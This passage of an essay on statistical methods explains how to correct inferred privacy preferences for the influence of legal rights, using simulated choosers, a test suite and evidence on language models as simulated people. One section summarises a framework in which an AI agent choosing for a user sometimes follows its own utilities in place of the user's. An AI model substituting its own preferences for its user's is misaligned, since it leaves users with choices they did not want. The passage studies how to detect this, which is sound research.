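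Other decisions depend on how many people want privacy, but only on whether the share is above some threshold. Suppose an assistant can ask each user before releasing her data. Asking costs everyone a little time, while releasing data without asking harms those who wanted privacy. Asking is worthwhile if

share who want privacy > cost of asking / harm of a wrong release

If the harm is 20 times the burden of asking, the threshold is 5%. The range from 10% to 52% lies above it, so the assistant should ask whichever baseline the developer prefers. If the harm is about 3.3 times the burden, the threshold is 30%. A true share of 52% would then justify asking, but 25.8% or 10% would not, so the developer has to choose a baseline to decide. If the threshold were 60%, the assistant shouldn't ask under any of these baselines.

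The threshold can still depend on a baseline if the developer measures harm in money. Suppose asking costs the equivalent of $1. In Winegar and Sunstein's survey, the median buying price of $5 gives a threshold of 20%, and the median selling price of $80 gives one of 1.25%. The range settles the decision at 1.25% but not at 20%. The developer can avoid this by measuring harm in some other way, such as counting the cases of fraud or dismissal that follow a leak, but she still has to judge how bad these are compared with a minute of a user's time.

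The decision to ask at a 5% threshold also depends on the range being correct. Sampling error isn't a serious threat, since with 1,000 users in regime B the 95% confidence interval around 10% runs from about 8% to 12%. Perverse reactions are a bigger threat because they could widen the range to between zero and 62%, and then even a 5% threshold would not settle the decision. Testing for them would therefore be a good use of research money. At a 30% threshold, more records from regimes A and B would help much less, because they would make the ends of the range more precise without narrowing it.

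## Testing corrections on simulated choosers

The usual test of a model, checking how well it predicts data held back from training, is a poor test of a correction. If a developer holds back some of regime A's records, the best prediction is that 52% of users choose privacy, so a model that keeps the law's influence scores better than one that removes it. To score the correction, she would need to know how many of these users prefer privacy apart from that influence, and the logs don't record this.

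In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) wanted to know how well a program can infer someone's reward from her behaviour. As here, nobody has access to a real person's true reward, so they used simulated choosers, whose preferences and constraints the researcher sets and therefore knows. A developer can run a correction on the choices of simulated choosers and compare the result with the preferences she set.

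### The procedure

The steps below use the privacy example, in which d is privacy's lead over $2 when neither side holds the right.

1. Set the preferences. Draw each user's lead from a logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that produces the Bradley–Terry formula. If its centre is d = −1.06, 25.8% of users prefer privacy.
2. Set the response to rights. For example, add a = 1.14 to the lead of a user who holds the right and subtract b = 1.14 from the lead of one who lacks it.
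3. Write the laws. Decide who holds the right in each regime, whether the holder may sell it, and at what price.
4. Generate the choices. A user who is free to choose takes privacy if her adjusted lead is above zero. On average, 520 of 1,000 users do so in regime A and 100 of 1,000 in regime B.
5. Hide the settings. Whoever runs the correction receives only what a real log would contain, such as the place, the date, the offer and the outcome.
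6. Apply the correction and save its estimate, with an interval if it gives one.
7. Compare the estimate with 25.8%. Repeat the whole exercise about 1,000 times with new random draws, then change the settings and start again.

The second step can make the test too easy, because a correction that assumes a and b are equal will always pass if the developer has set them equal. If she instead sets a at 0.50 and b at 1.78, keeping their total the same, about 36% of regime A users and 5.5% of regime B users choose privacy. The same correction then estimates that 15% of users prefer privacy, but the true figure is still 25.8%.

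### Four measures of success

Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the true value. Pooling the records from regimes A and B gives an estimate of 31%, so the bias of pooling is about +5 percentage points.

Coverage is the share of runs in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it in about 95% of runs, and with 1,000 runs a sound method will usually have coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. The interval around the pooled estimate runs from about 29% to 33%, so it almost never contains the true value of 25.8%. Collecting more records would make its coverage worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong number.

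Rank agreement is the share of pairs that the correction puts in the right order. With four kinds of data, there are six pairs. A correction that made all four leads over $2 too high by 0.5 would still order every pair correctly, so a developer who only needs to know which data to protect first could use it.

The last measure is the loss from acting on the corrected model:

loss = true value of the best action − true value of the action taken

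The earlier assistant asks users before releasing their data if it estimates that more than 30% want privacy, because a wrong release does about 3.3 times as much harm as asking. If 25.8% want privacy, the pooled estimate of 31% makes the assistant ask everyone when it should not. Asking does 1 unit of harm per user and releasing would do 0.86 on average, so the loss is 0.14. An estimate of 10% is much further from the truth but leads to the right decision, so its loss is zero. If 52% wanted privacy, however, an estimate of 10% would lead to a loss of 0.73 units per user.

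### A test suite

A reader could build the following five tests in an afternoon. Each regime has 1,000 users, and the logs contain only choices between privacy and $2 unless a test adds to them.

| Test | Settings | True share who prefer privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Removed options | d = −1.06 and a = b = 0, under regimes A, B and C | 25.8% |
| Changed valuation | d = −1.06 and a = b = 1.14, then unequal values of a and b, under regimes A and B | 25.8% |
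| Lasting effect | As above with a = b, but regime A then adopts regime B's law. Its users keep an extra lead of 1.10 for privacy, which halves every year | 25.8% |
| Sorting | a = b = 0. Of 800 victims of identity theft, 723 live in regime A and 77 in regime B. Privacy appeals to 70% of victims and 5% of other people | 31% |
| Identical choices | Three populations with d = +0.08, −1.06 and −2.20, and a and b adjusted so that all three choose alike | 52%, 25.8% or 10% |

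In the removed-options test, pooling all three regimes gives an estimate that 50.5% of users prefer privacy. A model that lists the legal options ignores regime C's records and gives 25.8%. Goldin and Reck's method, which uses people who would choose the same under two laws, also gives 25.8% when applied to regimes A and B. Mistakenly applying it to regimes B and C gives an estimate that 100% of consistent users prefer privacy, because nobody in regime C could take the money.

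A model that only lists options should fail the changed-valuation test, since both regimes offer the same two outcomes. Goldin and Reck's range of 10% to 52% contains the true value. Their figure of 17% is correct for consistent users but not for the whole population. A survey gives the right answer if the law doesn't affect what people say. The developer should also run a version in which half of the right's effect carries over into the survey answers, which adds 0.57 to the measured lead and raises the estimate to 38%.

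In the lasting-effect test, 25% of regime A's former owners buy privacy just after the reform, 16% a year later and 13% after two years. If the developer compares these figures with choices before the reform, her estimate for consistent users falls from 34% to 25% and then 21%, approaching the correct 17%. Just after the reform, her range for all users is 25% to 52%, which barely includes the true value. If the extra lead were 1.5 instead of 1.10, the lower end would rise to 33% and the range would exclude the true value. A method needs choices from several dates or a label for the earlier law to pass this test.

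The sorting test produces the usual 52% and 10% although the right has no effect on anyone. The gap arises because regime A has more victims of identity theft. If the log records the thefts, the developer can see that victims choose alike under both laws, as do non-victims. Reweighting each regime to match the whole population, in which 40% are victims, then gives 31% for both. If the log omits the thefts, she will attribute the entire gap to the law. The developer should run the test both with and without the thefts in the log. Pooling gives 31% in either case, but only because the regimes happen to have equal numbers of users, so a correction shouldn't be judged successful just because it matches the pooled figure.

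The identical-choices test uses the three equivalent populations described earlier, which all produce the same records. A method should give either a range or an estimate with the condition it depends on, such as "26% if holding the right and lacking it matter equally". A method that gives 26% with a narrow interval and no such condition fails, even on the population where the true value is 25.8%, because it reached that figure by assumption and would give the same answer for the other two populations, where it is wrong.

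If a 95% interval is valid for all three populations, it excludes each population's true value in at most 5% of runs. It therefore excludes one or more of the three values in at most 15% of runs, and in at least 85% it must cover the whole range from 10% to 52%. The developer should score a correction on its worst population rather than on the average of the three. She should also record the width of its intervals, because a method that always gave the interval 0% to 100% would have perfect coverage. The removed-options test would expose such a method, because the data in that test support a narrow interval.

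| Test | Listing legal options | Comparing regimes | Adding a survey | Labelling the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed options | Pass | Pass if it leaves out regime C | Pass | Pass for regimes A and B |
| Changed valuation | Fail | Pass if it gives a range | Pass if the right doesn't affect answers | Predicts choices but doesn't estimate d |
| Lasting effect | Fail | Fail soon after the reform | Pass if neither law affects answers | Predicts choices if the label includes the earlier law |
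| Sorting | Right only by luck | Pass if the log records the thefts | Pass if the right doesn't affect answers | Mispredicts a reform unless the log records the thefts |
| Identical choices | Fail | Pass if it gives a range | Pass if answers differ between the populations | Doesn't estimate d |

The developer can make the last test harder for survey-based methods. If the right lowers the survey's lead by 1.14 in the first population, does not change it in the second and raises it by 1.14 in the third, all three populations give the same survey answers and make the same choices. A survey-based method should then widen its range too, unless it has further evidence about how the right affects answers.

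### What researchers have tested this way

Psychologists who model decisions call this exercise parameter recovery, and econometricians call it a Monte Carlo study. Researchers check that a method can recover the values they put into a simulation before they trust it with data from real people. Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM in a similar way by simulating the missing feedback.

Experiments by Giles and Chan show how badly a method can perform when it assumes the wrong kind of chooser. Their simulated person moves around a 5 by 5 grid with two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4. This gives 25 possible rewards, so a blind guess has a 4% chance of being right. In one test, the person was still learning her way around, but the method assumed she already knew it. After 181 journeys, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Treating an experienced person as a learner was about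 as bad. When the method correctly treated a learner as a learner but had the wrong figure for how she learned, it often gave the true reward a probability of 20% or more. A developer should therefore include simulated choosers whose response to a right differs in form, as well as in size, from the response the correction assumes.

Jonnavittula and Losey instead simulated people with limits, such as one who could see only a short distance ahead and another who could steer only one of three racing cars at a time. They compared each robot with an ideal learner that knew the person's real options. This comparison would be useful in any test, because even an ideal learner is uncertain after a few choices, and a correction shouldn't be penalized for uncertainty that no learner could avoid. Their results on confidence conflicted with those of Freedman and colleagues, even though both teams simulated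 noisy choosers, so a developer shouldn't rely on results from a single simulated world.

A method can also respond correctly to ambiguity. Evans and colleagues, who built temptation and false beliefs into their simulated choosers, describe a walker who takes a long route to a vegetarian café in a town where the noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop, heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or wandering at random. Their model gives each of the three explanations a probability, as a correction should in the identical-choices test.

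Giles and Chan built their own version of that test, with four different rewards that make an experienced person behave identically. Their method learned nothing about the reward from watching her for 500 journeys, but it did identify the reward from watching a learner, with near certainty in the less noisy of two versions. They explain why with a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana. An experienced person has no reason to favour either action if both fruits are equally likely whichever she takes, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. But a learner who likes apples tends to repeat an action that brought her an apple and to switch after a banana.

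The months after a legal reform might be informative for the same reason, since populations that choose alike once they are used to a law may adjust to it differently. But Giles and Chan knew how their simulated people learned and built this into their method, whereas a developer would have to assume how real users adjust.

### Separating an AI's preferences from its user's

The economist Elchin Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies the same logic to an AI agent that chooses for a user. With probability α, the agent follows the user's utilities u, and otherwise it follows its own utilities v:

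P(x from S) = α · u(x) / Σu + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σv

The sums run over all the options in S. In his first worked example, the user values three options at 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the agent values them at 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2. When all three are available, the agent picks each a third of the time and appears indifferent. With only the first two, it picks the first 7 times in 15 and the second 8 times in 15. If the agent chose by a single set of scores, removing the third option could not change the ratio between the other two. An observer who also has the user's own choices can work out α from the size of the shift, and then calculate v.

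In the second example, the observer has only the agent's choices among four options. The method recovers both sets of utilities and their weights, 3/4 and 1/4, but does not identify which set belongs to the user, because swapping the two sets along with their weights would leave every choice probability the same. Suleymanov works with exact probabilities, so his examples show what an observer could recover in principle but not how many records she would need.

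A developer might try this model on people whose choices mix what they want with a habit they learned from the law. She would need more options than privacy and $2, because with only two there is nothing to remove. She would also face the labelling problem, since the method could return two rankings and she would have to decide which was the desire and which was the habit.

### Language models as simulated people

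Choosers simulated with formulas are more regular than real people, so a language model could play the users instead. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to about 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. They gave a language model most of each person's answers, and the model acted as that person's "digital twin" to predict the rest. The twins' accuracy was 72%, compared with 59% for random guessing. People who answered the same questions again some weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy.

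These figures make the twins look more accurate than they are. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects that included privacy. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%. The same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20. The twins estimated the average answer to a question about as accurately as a survey of ten people would.

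Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied too little and were too rational. A test with simulated users who are too alike includes too few people with unusual reasons for keeping or selling their data. If the users are also too rational, a legal right may barely affect their choices, so a correction that would fail on real people could pass.

The evidence on the endowment effect conflicts. In a well-known hypothetical problem, Toubia and colleagues' twins, like people, asked for more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. But the problem is old enough that the language model may have learned the usual result from its training text, a concern Peng and colleagues raise about such tests in general. The twins failed to reproduce several other classic results. When asked about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins.

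Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for buying and selling prices for the same objects. Its selling prices were systematically lower, the reverse of the human pattern, and other reasoning models they tested showed similar trends. One explanation they offer is that training models to be helpful makes them name fair prices instead of favouring themselves. A developer who used such a model to simulate choosers under regimes A and B would see the legal right shift choices in the opposite direction from human choices, and might adjust her correction to fit the simulation.

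Asking for a price may be part of the problem. If so, swapping objects would be a better test. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes a swapping test for simulated members of small societies such as the Aché. The researchers show a chatbot pictures of two foods, assign it one and offer to swap it for the other.

Models also differ from people, and from one another, in their other preferences. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), three of the four models tested gave away more money than people do in a game where the giver decides alone. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used the choices models made as travel assistants to calculate what the models would pay for features of a trip. The larger models' choices produced meaningful figures, but those for particular features deviated systematically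 from human benchmarks. Some of this evidence comes from small or superseded models, so a developer should repeat the tests on the model she plans to use.

Even if a language model imitated people faithfully, the developer would not know the true preferences behind its choices, and so could not check a correction against them. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives agents traits measured in real people, including their willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP). The researchers know which traits they put in the prompt, but not whether the agent acts on them or on tendencies from its training. The training text also came from people who lived under laws, so those tendencies may already reflect legal rights. It is safer to have a formula decide what each simulated user chooses, and have the language model write only the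 user's survey comments or explanation. The developer then has realistic text and still knows every user's settings.

### Who writes the answer key

In the changed-valuation test, d was defined as the truth and a and b as distortions, but the data were also compatible with other definitions. Another author could hold that owners' attachment to their privacy is a genuine want, and take d + a as the truth for regime A. She would generate exactly the same log but score corrections against a different true value. A correction that returned 25.8% would have no bias under the first definition and a bias of −26 percentage points under the second.

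Passing the suite therefore shows that a correction finds what the suite's author calls desire, if people respond to rights as she simulated. Failing is still informative, because a correction that can't recover d when d exists and the author has defined it will not do better with real users, for whom the definition is in dispute. The developer should publish the key with the results, and ideally score the same runs under both keys, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of key.

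### Partial checks on real people

Some experiments on real people can partly check a correction. If researchers assign a right at random, as in the gift-card experiment, they learn how much it changes choices among people who are otherwise alike. A developer can apply a correction she developed on ordinary logs to data from two countries, estimate the right's effect, and compare the estimate with the experiment's result. In the sorting population, the logs show a gap of 42 percentage points, while the experiment would show none. But the experiment measures only the total effect, a + b, and not d.

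A change in the law offers a similar check on a larger scale. Before the reform takes effect, the developer fixes her model and records a prediction of what users will do under the new law. She must not adjust the model once the new choices arrive. She should also make a prediction for a country whose law stays the same, so that a scandal about data leaks, for example, doesn't look like an effect of the reform. If regime A adopts regime B's law, the possible explanations for the original gap predict different results:

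| Explanation of the gap between regimes A and B | Former owners who buy privacy just after the reform | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| The right changes choices, and its effect ends with the law | 10% | 10% |
| The right changes choices, and its effect fades by half each year | 25% | 13% |
| People who want privacy already lived in regime A | 52% | 52% |

This would show a developer whether she had confused the law's effect with the traits of the people who live under it. But reforms are rare and often change several rules at once, so one successful prediction is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The check also can't distinguish the populations in the identical-choices test, since all three would move from 52% to 10%.

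Researchers can come closer to knowing real people's true preferences by assigning them goals. Jonnavittula and Losey did this with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks, such as carrying a cup upright. Because the researchers knew the aim of each task, they could measure how far the robot's inferred reward was from the true one. For legal rights, an experimenter could hand out tokens and promise to buy them back at a fixed price, which would establish what each token is worth to its owner. But the experiments Sunstein cites found no gap between buying and selling prices for such tokens, so fixing the value in advance seems to remove the effect the correction is meant to handle.
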